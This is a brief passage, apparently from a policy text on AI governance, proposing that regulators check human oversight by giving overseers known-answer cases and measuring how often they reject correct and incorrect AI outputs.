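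Regulators could test that last step by asking organisations to give overseers sample cases with known answers, some where the AI is right and some where it is wrong, and to report how often the overseers reject the AI's output in each group.
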